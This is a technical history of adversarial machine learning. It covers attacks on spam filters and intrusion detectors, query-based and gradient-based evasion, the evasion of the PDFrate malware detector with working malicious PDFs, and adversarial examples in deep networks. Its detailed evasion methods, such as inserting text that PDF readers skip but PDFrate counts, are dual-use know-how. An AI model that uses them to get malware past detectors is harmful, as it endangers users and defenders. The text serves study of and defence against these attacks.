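Assuming that the attacker has perfect knowledge is often unrealistic, but it gives the designer a worst case. A system that is safe only against an attacker who lacks some piece of information relies on secrecy, and security researchers have long distrusted such "security by obscurity". Biggio, Corona and colleagues therefore recommend assuming that the attacker knows at least the features and the learning algorithm. Measuring the worst case also requires finding the best attack. For a linear filter, going through the words in order of weight finds it, but for other classifiers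 a search may miss it and make the system look safer than it is.

### Security evaluation curves

A designer draws a security evaluation curve by varying one limit on the attacker and keeping the rest of the threat model fixed. For each value of the limit, they compute the best attack, apply it to the test data (or to the training data, for poisoning) and measure performance again.

For the spam filters, Biggio and colleagues measured the share of spam caught at every false positive rate from 0 to 10 per cent and took the area under the resulting curve. A perfect filter scores 0.1, and a filter that catches no spam at these rates scores 0. They ignored higher false positive rates because nobody would use a filter that blocks so much legitimate email.

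Biggio and colleagues compared two values of the intrusion detector's γ, a kernel parameter that controls how far each training packet's influence reaches. With γ = 0.5, each packet affected only its close neighbours. This fitted normal traffic slightly better than γ = 0.01, but it also produced a separate peak in the score around each poisoned packet, and the real intrusions fell under those peaks. With γ = 0.01, each packet's influence spread out, and the many normal packets outweighed the few poisoned ones. Biggio and colleagues advise choosing γ = 0.01 unless the designer is confident that an attacker can poison only a tiny share of the training data.

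Because not every attacker uses the strongest attack, the framework treats malicious inputs as a mixture of altered and unaltered ones. Suppose a filter catches 95 per cent of ordinary spam but only 10 per cent of disguised spam. If 30 per cent of spam is disguised, the filter catches 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 10 = 69.5 per cent of all spam. Biggio and colleagues assumed in their spam experiment that spammers disguised every message.

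Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the data used. Mathematical analysis can avoid this dependence, but it needs a complete model of the problem and the attacker, which is hard to build for a real application. A curve also covers only the kind of change the designer thought to simulate, and spammers had already made many changes that designers had not anticipated.

### Image spam and the arms race

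In 2005, according to Biggio and Roli, spammers started putting their message in an attached image, where text filters could not read it. They sent huge amounts of this image spam in 2006 and 2007. Designers responded with software that extracts text from images, and with signatures that match copies of known spam images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, which defeated both. The noise resembled that in CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out automated programs. Researchers next trained classifiers on visual features that distinguish spam images from photographs and charts.

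Image spam later declined, but it is not clear that the classifiers were responsible. Biggio, Corona and colleagues note that images also took spammers longer to make and more bandwidth to send. They suggest that the spammers' next step would have been to imitate the features of legitimate images, but the extra colours and detail would have produced larger files that needed even more bandwidth.

Biggio and colleagues call this a reactive arms race, because each side waits for the other's move and then responds. They argue that designers should instead run a proactive arms race before releasing a system, by simulating likely attacks, fixing the weaknesses they find and repeating the process on the new design. Real attackers then need more time and skill to find a weakness, so the system should last longer between repairs, although it will not be permanently secure.

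Image spam is a difficult case for the proactive approach. A designer who had tested a text filter against messages with 10, 20 or 50 changed words would have learned nothing about messages with no text. Biggio, Corona and colleagues concede that the approach does not account for unknown or changing aspects of the attacker. They also mention theoretical work in which a defender who only reacts, using a suitable learning algorithm, can compete with a proactive one. That work uses abstract models, so it is weak evidence about real filters, but it suggests that fast retraining remains useful however well a designer prepares.

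### Mimicry in intrusion detection

Intrusion detectors had a similar history. The older ones, called misuse detectors, compare network traffic with signatures of known attacks, and an attacker can evade them by slightly changing the attack code. Anomaly detectors instead build a statistical model of normal traffic and raise an alarm at anything that differs from it. They can catch new attacks, but they raise many false alarms because harmless traffic is sometimes unusual.

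In 2002, two years before the first papers on adversarial spam, Wagner and Soto and, separately, Tan and colleagues evaded real anomaly detectors by modifying exploits so that the sequence of operations resembled normal behaviour. In these "mimicry attacks", the attacker studied the detector offline, and so needed detailed knowledge of it but did not have to send it test queries.

*Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006), by Fogla and colleagues, applied the idea to network packets and showed that disguised packets can mimic legitimate traffic and evade detection. The features of many detectors make this easier. The detector that Biggio and colleagues tested, for example, describes each packet by how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs and ignores their order. Suppose there were only two byte values, A and B, and normal packets contained equal numbers of each. An intrusion with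 30 As and 10 Bs would stand out, but adding 20 Bs as filler would give it a normal profile. With 256 values, the attacker must match far more frequencies at once, and the packet must still carry out the intrusion.

### Evading convex classifiers with queries

An attacker who cannot study the detector may still be able to query it. Lowd and Meek had shown how to use queries to evade linear classifiers. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) extended the result to classifiers for which either the blocked inputs or the passing inputs form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a ball or a cube. Linear classifiers meet this condition because both sides of a flat boundary are convex. So do anomaly detectors that block everything outside a sphere around normal traffic.

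As in Lowd and Meek's work, the attacker aims to find an input that the classifier lets through and whose weighted l1 distance from the attacker's ideal input is at most 1 + ε times the minimum. If the set of blocked inputs is convex, the attack narrows down this minimum distance.

1. Pick a cost C between the highest cost known to be too low and the lowest cost known to be enough.
2. Query the inputs that differ from the ideal one in a single feature, raised or lowered by an amount that costs C. With D features, there are 2D of these inputs.
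3. If the classifier blocks all of them, it also blocks everything that costs C or less, because every such input lies between blocked ones. The minimum cost must then be higher than C.
4. If one of them passes, C is enough. The attacker stops querying at that cost and drops every direction that the classifier has just blocked, since it cannot contain a cheaper solution.
5. Repeat until the two costs differ by a factor of at most 1 + ε.

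With D = 100 features and a minimum cost known to lie between 1 and 16, an attacker can get within 10 per cent of that minimum in five rounds and at most 1,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues also found a version that needs fewer queries, and proved that no method can guarantee success with fewer than D. Their method beats Lowd and Meek's on linear classifiers without working out the weights. For convex sets in general, reconstructing the whole boundary can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with D, so an attacker can need far fewer queries by looking only for one good input.

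If the passing set is convex, as with the spherical anomaly detector, checking single-feature changes is not enough, because reaching the passing input closest to the ideal one may require changes to several features. The attacker instead takes a random walk through the passing set and repeatedly cuts away the part farther from the ideal input. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of features, D, but it grows roughly as D⁵, so 100 features require about 10 billion queries, before constant factors.

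The choice of distance matters even more. For a convex blocked set and an l2 cost, Nelson and colleagues proved that any method needs, in the worst case, at least

[(1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((D − 2)/2)

queries. With 100 features, getting within a factor of 2 of the minimum can take over a million queries, and getting within 10 per cent can take about 10³⁷. An l1 ball has only 2D corners, and if the classifier blocks all of them it blocks the whole ball. An l2 ball is round, so the attacker needs an enormous number of blocked points to enclose it tightly. This protects a designer less than it may seem to, because it is a worst case over all convex sets, and a particular classifier may be much easier to evade.

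The attacks also rely on assumptions that might not hold for a real attacker. Nelson and colleagues let the attacker query any combination of feature values, whereas a spammer has to write an email that produces those values. They also assume that the classifier's answers are free of noise and that the classifier does not change during the attack. A defender could spot the single-feature method fairly easily, since all its queries are variations on the input that the attacker wants to get through.

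Nelson and colleagues left open whether similar methods would work on support vector machines with kernels, whose blocked and passing sets need not be convex. Neural networks can also have boundaries that curve in both directions. With such boundaries, a point can be blocked even though a point closer to the attacker's original input, in the same direction, would pass. In 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked both kinds of classifier by following the gradient of the classifier's score, g, but without a guarantee that the change to the input would be close to the smallest possible.

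## Gradient-based evasion of nonlinear classifiers, 2013

Nonlinear classifiers at first looked very hard to evade. In *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (2013), Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and tried to evade it. Their strongest attack worked about half the time on a linear support vector machine and almost never on a nonlinear one. Later that year, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which they wrote with Biggio and others, showed that nonlinear classifiers were vulnerable too.

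A PDF file consists of objects, such as pages, fonts, images and scripts, that refer to one another. Šrndić and Laskov's detector classifies a file by how its objects connect, not by what they contain. Each feature is a path through the file's structure, from the root down to a single item, and is 1 if the file contains that path and 0 otherwise. They kept the 6,087 paths, out of more than 9 million, that occurred in at least 1,000 of their 659,000 files. Their best classifier was a support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which scores a file by its similarity to malicious and legitimate training examples. It missed 44 of about 38,000 malicious files and blocked 10 of about 90,000 legitimate ones.

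Šrndić and Laskov assumed an attacker who knows the whole classifier and can add content to a malicious file but not remove any, since removing parts might break the exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw in the PDF reader. Adding a single feature to a real malicious file was enough to evade a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests. To evade the linear support vector machine, the attacker adds the features with the most negative weights. The example that evaded the linear classifier did not work on the RBF one, so they tried mimicry, copying all the paths from the legitimate file with the most clearly legitimate score into 5,000 malicious feature vectors. The number of missed files rose from 28 to 30. They give this as a success rate of 0.025 per cent, although 2 in 5,000 is 0.04 per cent. The same attack reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to about 50 per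 cent.

Šrndić and Laskov had no rigorous explanation for this result. They suspected that the nonlinear kernel hides which features matter to the classifier, so an attacker cannot work out what to change. But their mimicry attack jumps to a single point and does not use the score to search for a better one, so its failure does not mean that no better point exists. A ten-week trial of the same detector also gave some reason for doubt. In one week the detector missed 37 per cent of the malicious files, because 1,842 of them had an identical structure that fell just on the wrong side of the boundary. These files were probably generated automatically by one source, perhaps without this detector in mind. The detector caught such files once they were in its training data.

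### Descending the score

Biggio and colleagues treated evasion as a search. Starting from a malicious input x⁰, the attacker looks for the input x that solves

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

In a nonlinear classifier, the most useful change depends on the current input x. For each feature, the gradient ∇g(x) gives the rate at which g rises at x as that feature increases. Biggio and colleagues, who drew on earlier work by Golland on kernel classifiers, use the gradient as follows.

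1. Compute the gradient at the current point and scale it to length 1.
2. Move a fixed distance t in the opposite direction, which lowers g fastest.
3. If the new point is more than d_max from x⁰, move it back to the edge of the allowed region. This is called projection.
4. Repeat until a step lowers g by less than a small amount ε.

The attacker pushes g as low as the budget allows instead of stopping just past the boundary, because a slightly stricter threshold would catch an input that barely passes. The extra margin also allows for error when the attacker has only an estimate of g.

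The method works on any classifier whose score has a gradient almost everywhere. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights w, whatever the input. For a support vector machine, the score is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to training examples, so the gradient is a sum as well:

g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢk(x, xᵢ) + b

∇g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ∇k(x, xᵢ)

Here yᵢ is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a legitimate one, and αᵢ is the weight that training gave it. With the RBF kernel, the similarity k and its gradient are

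k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ|x − xᵢ|²)

∇k(x, xᵢ) = −2γ k(x, xᵢ)(x − xᵢ)

During the descent, each legitimate example therefore pulls the point towards itself and each malicious one pushes it away. The similarity shrinks very quickly with distance, so faraway examples have almost no effect.

Biggio and colleagues also attacked neural networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit k computes a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights vₖᵢ, and a sigmoid function squeezes the sum into a value δₖ between 0 and 1. The output unit does the same to the hidden values, with weights wₖ. The chain rule of calculus then gives the gradient for input feature i:

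∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) Σₖ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖᵢ

The attacker only needs to know which direction from the current point lowers the classifier's score. This doesn't require inverting the nonlinear transformation, which Šrndić and Laskov had thought would protect their detector.

### A small example

Suppose an RBF classifier has two features and only two training examples, a malicious one at (0, 0) and a legitimate one at (2, 0). With γ = 0.25 and equal weights, its score is

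g(x) = exp(−0.25|x − (0,0)|²) − exp(−0.25|x − (2,0)|²)

The attacker starts at (0.5, 0) and takes steps of 0.25. The slope is −0.66 along the first feature and zero along the second, so the point moves straight towards the legitimate example.

| Point | g(x) | Position |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.37 | Malicious side |
| (0.75, 0) | 0.19 | Malicious side |
| (1, 0) | 0 | On the boundary |
| (1.25, 0) | −0.19 | Legitimate side |

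If the budget were only 0.6, the third step would exceed it, and projection would bring the point back to (1.1, 0), where g is about −0.08. With a large budget, the descent continues past the legitimate example because moving farther from the malicious one still lowers the score. It ends at about (2.5, 0), where g reaches its minimum of −0.73.

Now suppose the attacker starts at (−6, 0). Both similarities are close to zero there, so g is about 0.0001 and its slope about 0.0004, less than a thousandth of the slope at the first starting point. The slope also leads the wrong way, because the malicious example is the nearer of the two and g falls fastest to the left, away from both. As the input moves left, g approaches zero but never goes below it, and the search soon stops with the input still on the malicious side.

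### Whole numbers and additions

Many features take only discrete values, such as whether a word is present or how many images a file contains, so an ordinary gradient step usually ends between two valid inputs. The attacker could evaluate g at every valid neighbour of the current point, but this takes many evaluations. In their 2014 chapter on support vector machines, Biggio and colleagues instead consider only the features that the attacker can change in the direction that helps evasion, and choose the one with the largest absolute gradient entry.

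For example, suppose the gradient of the classifier's score at a malicious PDF is +0.8 for JavaScript keywords, −0.5 for fonts and −0.2 for pages. Removing a JavaScript keyword would lower the score fastest, but it might disable the exploit. An attacker who can only add content adds a font instead and computes the gradient again. Because the gradient gives the slope only at the starting point, adding one whole unit of a feature can raise the score even when the gradient for that feature is negative, so the attacker skips any change that does so.

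### Attacking a copy

An attacker who does not know the trained classifier can instead use gradient descent to lower the score of a surrogate. Biggio and colleagues assumed that this attacker knows the features and the type of classifier. If possible, the attacker trains the surrogate on labels assigned by the target, so that it copies the target's mistakes too. An attacker who cannot get those labels can use the true ones, which work nearly as well if the target is accurate.

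Lowd and Meek's attacks needed thousands of queries because they searched on the target, choosing each query based on the answers to earlier ones. Here the attacker queries the target with a fixed set of ordinary files, then does all the searching offline on the surrogate ĝ. However, ĝ may differ from g, so an input that evades the surrogate may not evade the target.

### The mimicry term

Gradient descent can fail in two related ways. It can reach a flat region where g is still positive, as in the example that started at (−6, 0), or it can move into parts of the feature space that contain no training data. Training does little to constrain the score there, and a surrogate trained on a small sample is especially unreliable.

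Biggio and colleagues dealt with both by adding a term that rewards similarity to known legitimate samples:

F(x) = ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n samples that the classifier labels as legitimate and estimates how densely such samples surround x, using a kernel whose reach depends on the constant h. The constant λ sets the weight of this density relative to the score. With λ = 0, the attack is plain gradient descent on ĝ. The new term is called the mimicry component, after the mimicry attacks on intrusion detectors, though it pulls the input towards many legitimate samples at once and the attacker still uses the score.

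In the example, suppose the attacker knows the legitimate sample at (2, 0) and uses the kernel exp(−distance/10) with λ = 10. At (−6, 0), the density term has a slope of about 0.45, much larger than the slope of g, so the point moves right. It passes over the malicious example, where g rises to 0.63, and reaches the boundary after 28 steps. It settles at (2, 0), where g is −0.63. The attack now works, but it needs a budget of more than 7.

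Whether the density term helps depends on the shape of the decision boundary. Some classifiers enclose the malicious examples and treat everything outside as legitimate. The attacker can then evade the classifier by moving away from those examples in almost any direction, and the density term only makes the route longer. It can even steer the attack away from a nearby point that would have evaded the classifier but resembles no real sample, which matters most when the attacker can make only small changes. Other classifiers enclose the legitimate examples and treat everything else as malicious. The attacker then has to find the enclosed region, and the density term helps by guiding the attack toward it.

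### Tests on digits and PDF files

Biggio and colleagues first illustrated the attack on a linear support vector machine trained on 100 images of handwritten 3s and 7s. They altered a 3 so that the classifier classified it as a 7. Each image had 784 pixels, and the l1 budget of about 19.6 allowed roughly 20 of them to change from black to white. Without the mimicry term, the score fell quickly, and the altered image fooled the classifier while looking only faintly like a 7. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. The attacker did not need the term here because plain descent works well on a linear classifier. In his 2025 keynote, Biggio describes the digit classifier as nonlinear, but the paper specifies a linear kernel.

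The main test used 500 malicious PDF files from Contagio, a public collection, and 500 legitimate ones from the web. Each feature was the number of times one of about 100 keywords occurred in the file. Keywords mark the type of each object, such as a page or a script. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but not remove any. Biggio and colleagues set each classifier's threshold to block 0.5 per cent of legitimate files, then measured how many malicious files it missed as the number of added keywords grew. They repeated this on five random splits of the data, each with 500 files for training and 500 for testing.

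An attacker with perfect knowledge could almost always evade the linear support vector machine by adding 5 to 10 keywords. The linear classifier's gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the most useful keyword until its count reached the limit of 100, then moved on to the next. The most useful keyword was usually "/Linearized", which in this collection occurred mainly in legitimate files. The RBF classifiers took somewhat more keywords to evade, but their error rates also rose as the attacker added more.

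Attacks using surrogates trained on only 100 files did nearly as well as attacks with perfect knowledge of the target. The attacker had the advantage of knowing the features, using the same type of classifier as the target, and drawing the 100 files from the same collection as the target's training data. Using the target's labels instead of the true ones made little difference, because the target classified almost every file correctly.

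The neural networks at first seemed much safer than the support vector machines, because plain descent stopped after a few steps for most malicious files. Much of this is due to the factor g(1 − g) in the gradient. The factor is 0.25 at the midpoint of the sigmoid, where g is 0.5, but only about 0.001 for a file with a score of 0.999, which makes the slope about 250 times smaller. Scaling the gradient to length 1 does not help, because a full step still barely lowers g and the search stops.

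With the mimicry term (λ = 500), the attack evaded the neural networks far more often, whether the attacker had the real network or a surrogate. It also evaded one of the RBF classifiers (γ = 1) significantly more often. The term made the attack less effective against the linear classifier, as it had on the digits. The networks had therefore seemed secure because the search was weak. An attacker who knew the network could also have minimised the weighted sum inside the output sigmoid, which ranks inputs in the same order as g but whose gradient lacks the factor g(1 − g). Flat gradients later misled designers of deep networks as well, a problem researchers called gradient masking.

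This experiment refutes Šrndić and Laskov's general explanation that a nonlinear kernel protects a classifier because an attacker cannot work backwards through it. It does not give a corrected success rate for their classifier, because it used a small data set and different features. Its features were keyword counts, which an attacker can raise many times over, whereas their detector counts each path only once.

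Biggio and colleagues suggested enclosing the legitimate class more tightly by penalising classifiers that label empty regions of the feature space as legitimate. Attackers would then have to imitate real legitimate files closely, which may be impossible for a file that must also contain a working exploit. Designers could also add simulated attacks to the training data. The researchers expected both defences to block more legitimate files, but did not test either one.

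### From features back to files

The attack outputs a list of numbers, but the attacker needs a file that opens and still does its damage. Such a file is fairly easy to make when the numbers are keyword counts. The PDF format lets an author update a document by appending a new version, with its own objects and index, to the end of the file. An attacker can raise the count of "/Comment" keywords by inserting comments, and that of "/PageLayout" by adding pages. Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto (2019), in *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, give this ease of adding material as one reason researchers have attacked PDF detectors more than detectors for any other kind of infected document.

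Other features are much harder to control. Some detectors count short sequences of bytes, which overlap, so an attacker who inserts one sequence also creates others. Biggio and colleagues proposed changing the real object at every step of the descent and continuing from the resulting features. They left this to future work, along with classifiers that have no gradient, such as decision trees.

Šrndić and Laskov, in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), addressed both problems by attacking a system already in use. PDFrate was a free online service that scored any uploaded PDF on how likely it was to be malicious. It used a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and the score was the percentage that voted "malicious". Its designers had described 135 of its 202 features. Šrndić and Laskov could set 35 of these freely and increase another 33, which gave them some control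 over a third of the total.

Šrndić and Laskov changed the features without disturbing the exploit by using a difference between how PDFrate and PDF readers process a file. A PDF reader starts at the end of the file, where the trailer gives the location of an index of objects, and jumps there. PDFrate instead searched the raw bytes from beginning to end for certain patterns. Šrndić and Laskov moved the trailer further from the index and put new text in between, which PDF readers skip but PDFrate counted. In a file with 5 "obj" markers, inserting "obj obj" raised the count to 7. Inserting an author field with a three-letter name made PDFrate record a name of that length, because it usually used the last author field it found.

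Even so, the finished file rarely had exactly the features that the attack specified. The table shows some values for one of their files.

| Feature | Original file | Requested by the attack | Finished file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of author name | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| JavaScript keywords | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| File size in bytes | 2,726 | −426,760 | 26,782 |
| Relative position of first form | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.007 |

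The attack had also specified an author name with two lower-case letters, one capital, three digits and five other characters, which add up to 11 characters, not 0. A file also cannot have a negative size. The inserted text made the file almost ten times as long, so the form was now much closer to the beginning relative to the file's length, although it had not moved. Šrndić and Laskov ran the whole attack on the feature vector without trying to account for all these connections, then translated the result into a file as well as they could and relied on the file being close enough.

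### Evading PDFrate

A random forest has no useful gradient, because its score jumps when an input crosses the threshold of one of its tests. Šrndić and Laskov therefore trained an RBF support vector machine as a surrogate and ran the 2013 attack on it, including the mimicry term. For comparison, they tried simple mimicry, in which they copied the features of 30 different legitimate files onto each malicious one and submitted the version that did best against a local classifier. They attacked with 100 malicious files from PDFrate's training data, which should have been among the hardest to disguise. Before the attack, all but three scored 100 per cent.

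An attacker who knew only the features could lower the median score to about 42 per cent with mimicry and about 34 per cent with the gradient attack. With PDFrate's training data as well, the gradient attack reached 29 per cent. Mimicry reached 28 per cent when the attacker had the training data and the right type of classifier, and could build a close copy of PDFrate. PDFrate did not publish a threshold, but at a cutoff of 50 per cent, at least three quarters of the files would have evaded detection in every case except mimicry by an attacker who knew only the features. Wepawet, an online malware analysis service, confirmed that the altered files were still malicious.

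The extra knowledge helped the gradient attack surprisingly little. A surrogate trained without PDFrate's training data labelled only 61 per cent of that data correctly, yet the attack built on it came within 6 percentage points of the best result. The gradient attack transferred only partly to PDFrate, which is a very different kind of model from the surrogate. It moved every file far onto the legitimate side of the surrogate's boundary, but on average about 30 per cent of PDFrate's trees still voted "malicious".

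PDFrate was an easy target in some respects, because its designers had documented many of its features and the model under attack was never retrained. A designer who knew to look between the index and the trailer could also easily detect the inserted text. Šrndić and Laskov thought an attacker could hide the changes better by rewriting the file itself, but with a greater risk of breaking the exploit.

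Šrndić and Laskov also tested a defence proposed by PDFrate's designers, Smutz and Stavrou. The defence alters some of the malicious training examples as an attacker might, replacing their most important features with random values typical of legitimate files. It worked well against an attacker who altered files in exactly this way, but against Šrndić and Laskov's own mimicry attack, the retrained classifier's accuracy was below 10 per cent. Retraining it on examples of the mimicry attack restored its accuracy, but a designer would have to guess correctly which attack to prepare for.

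The same experiment showed that tests on feature vectors can also exaggerate the danger. Smutz and Stavrou's attack severely reduced accuracy when Šrndić and Laskov carried it out on feature vectors, but it had little effect when they made actual files. They could alter only five of the ten most important features, and changing some features disturbed others.

### Starting from a working file

An attacker can avoid the translation problem by starting with a legitimate file and hiding the malware in it. Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto (2013), in *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb*, called this reverse mimicry and used it to evade several PDF detectors with real samples. Because the file's structure is already legitimate, the attacker needs to add only what the exploit requires. The attack is suited to evading detectors that judge a file by its overall structure, such as Šrndić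 and Laskov's. It requires neither a gradient nor knowledge of the trained classifier.

Designers can also make additions less useful to attackers. In *PDF-Malware*, Fleury, Dubrunquez and Alouani (2021) evaded a neural network with more than 98 per cent of their malicious files by adding empty objects until each file had about as many objects as a normal document. When they capped every feature at 1, so that the detector recorded only whether an object type was present, the attack failed completely. But the cap discards information, and they tested it only against this attack. Šrndić and Laskov's 2013 detector already recorded only whether features were present, and their linear classifier was still easy to evade because an attacker can add many different features once each.

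Later attacks on Windows programs consider only changes that keep the program working. As Biggio explained in his 2025 keynote, the attacker first makes room for extra bytes where they do not affect what the program does, then searches only over the values of those bytes. The attacker therefore never has to translate a result back into a working program. If the detector is a neural network that reads raw bytes and the attacker has a copy, its gradient can guide the search. Otherwise, the attacker can copy sections from harmless programs into the malware and choose what to insert with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the most successful candidates. Biggio's group reported that this second method also got malware past some commercial antivirus products.

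## Adversarial examples in deep networks and the defences that failed, 2013 to 2026

The classifiers that researchers had evaded by 2013 were mostly small, and their inputs were mostly emails and files. Object recognition had meanwhile moved to deep neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of simple units. One of them, AlexNet, won the ImageNet competition in 2012. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (December 2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that they could make such networks mislabel every picture they tried, with changes a person could hardly see. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Researchers have been trying to build networks that resist such changes ever since, but most published defences failed once someone designed an attack against them.

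### The smallest change that alters a label

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues wanted to see what deep networks had learned, rather than to study security, so they looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change visibly, and were surprised when the pictures looked the same as before.

For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the change r that solves

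minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Here f(x) is the label that the network gives to x, and ‖r‖₂ is the l2 distance. Solving this exactly is too hard for a deep network, so they solved an easier problem:

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is large when the network gives label l a low probability, and c sets how heavily the search penalises changes to the image. If c is too high, the image hardly changes and keeps its label. The search tries different values of c to find a small change that makes the network assign label l, though not always the smallest one.

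Small distortions made AlexNet label a varied set of pictures "ostrich". They averaged 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. The attack also worked on networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits. One small network misclassified only 1.64 per cent of new digits, but distortions averaging 0.058 reduced its accuracy on its own training images to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them still got the right label.

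A network's performance under random noise is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against a deliberate search. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" that are too improbable to turn up in a test set but are close to almost every image. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change to its input. Multiplying the limits for the eight layers gives a limit of nearly 800,000 times for the whole network. This does not prove that adversarial examples exist, but a small limit would have ruled them out.

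### Transfer between networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fooled another, a property called transferability. To measure it, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves. They trained one network on the first half, made adversarial examples for it, and tested them on two other networks. One of these was trained on the same half but had different layer sizes, while the other had the same layer sizes but was trained on the second half. The table shows how often each of them misclassified the examples.

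| Change to the test images | Different sizes, same images | Same sizes, different images |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools the first network (about 0.06) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of the same strength | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| The smallest change, enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of strength 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes that fooled one network transferred poorly to a network with different training data, though still better than noise. Enlarging them by less than a factor of two made them transfer much better. The two networks' decision boundaries lie in slightly different places, so an image that has only just crossed one may not have reached the other.

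### Small changes and confident errors

The attacks that look for the smallest change are called minimum-distance attacks. Dalvi and colleagues, and Lowd and Meek, had set their spammers the same kind of problem. A maximum-confidence attack, like the gradient attack of 2013, instead fixes a budget and makes the error as decisive as the budget allows. For an image whose true class is k, Biggio and Roli write it as

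maximise [highest score of any other class] − [score of class k], subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

They reject the idea that adversarial examples should be as close as possible to the original. A minimum-distance attack measures how sensitive a classifier is, but a slightly stricter threshold can defeat it, as with the spam filters. They add that an average minimum distance gives no guarantee for the worst case, which is a fair objection to reporting only the average. If the search found the true minimum for every image, however, a designer could count how many minima fall within each budget and draw the same security evaluation curve. The stronger reason to prefer examples that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence is that they transfer better and, as designers found in 2016, get past defences that stop minimal ones.

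### When did the field begin?

Many later papers date adversarial machine learning from the work of Szegedy and colleagues, presented at a conference in 2014. Biggio and Roli object that the field was ten years old by then. It had a taxonomy from 2006 and a workshop at a leading machine learning conference in 2007. They also argue that researchers on deep networks rediscovered several known methods, including surrogate models and gradient attacks with repeated projection, both of which were in Biggio and colleagues' 2013 paper.

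The evidence supports Biggio and Roli on the dates. None of the thirteen works that Szegedy and colleagues cite is about evasion, which fits the account that they discovered adversarial examples independently. One of Biggio and Roli's claims for priority is weaker, because they credit their 2013 paper with the first adversarial examples against nonlinear classifiers of handwritten digits, but the digit classifier in that paper was linear.

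The later paper's new finding was that the best image classifiers of the day, which seemed to recognise objects much as people do, failed on changes too small to notice. This was surprising, whereas nobody was surprised that a spammer could pass a filter by pasting in fifty good words. The transfer of adversarial examples between networks with different layers and different training images was also new, because the 2013 surrogates were of the same type as their targets. By 2018, papers on deep networks often cited both works for the discovery.

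### A linear explanation and a one-step attack

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

Take a linear score w·x, and let the attacker change every input by at most ε. A change η moves the score by w·η. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative:

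η = ε sign(w)

w·η = ε Σ |wᵢ| = εmn

Here n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. If m is 0.01 and each input changes by 0.01, the l∞ distance is only 0.01, but the score moves by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 15.

If the signs are random instead, the contributions mostly cancel. With every weight of size 0.01, the typical movement is 0.01 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.04, nearly 400 times smaller. This is why networks can tolerate heavy noise but fail on a faint, well-chosen pattern. Whether a movement of 15 changes the label depends on how far apart the scores of ordinary images are, which the argument does not establish.

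A deep network has no single list of weights, but the gradient of its loss plays the same part near a given image. Replacing w with this gradient gives the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

L is the loss for the correct label y, and θ is the network's weights. The attack raises the loss with a single gradient calculation, whereas Szegedy and colleagues needed a long search. The linear argument is exact for logistic regression. An ε of 0.25 raised the error rate of a logistic regression classifier that tells 3s from 7s to 99 per cent, up from 1.6 per cent. A deeper network mislabelled 89.4 per cent of altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. An ε of 0.25 is a visible change, but people can still read the digits because nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white. Goodfellow and colleagues also showed an ImageNet example with an ε of only 0.007.

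They took the success of such a crude method as evidence for the linear explanation. Later measurements partly contradict that explanation. Many modern networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight line from an image to its adversarial example. The two lay in different regions, and the line crossed more regions than a line in a random direction did. The explanation assumed that the networks were linear over the distance of the attack, and this result shows that they are not. The sign of the gradient can still be a good guide for the attack, since gradients in neighbouring regions may point in similar directions.

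### Repeated steps and adversarial training

One large step can overshoot when the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one, as the 2013 attack on PDF detectors did. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made a version of it the standard test for image classifiers. This version starts from a random point within ε of the original image. Each step moves every pixel by the same small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. Projection then moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit.

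The attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, could change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 levels, in steps of 2. Seven steps could move a pixel by 14 levels, so the projection is needed to keep the change within the limit.

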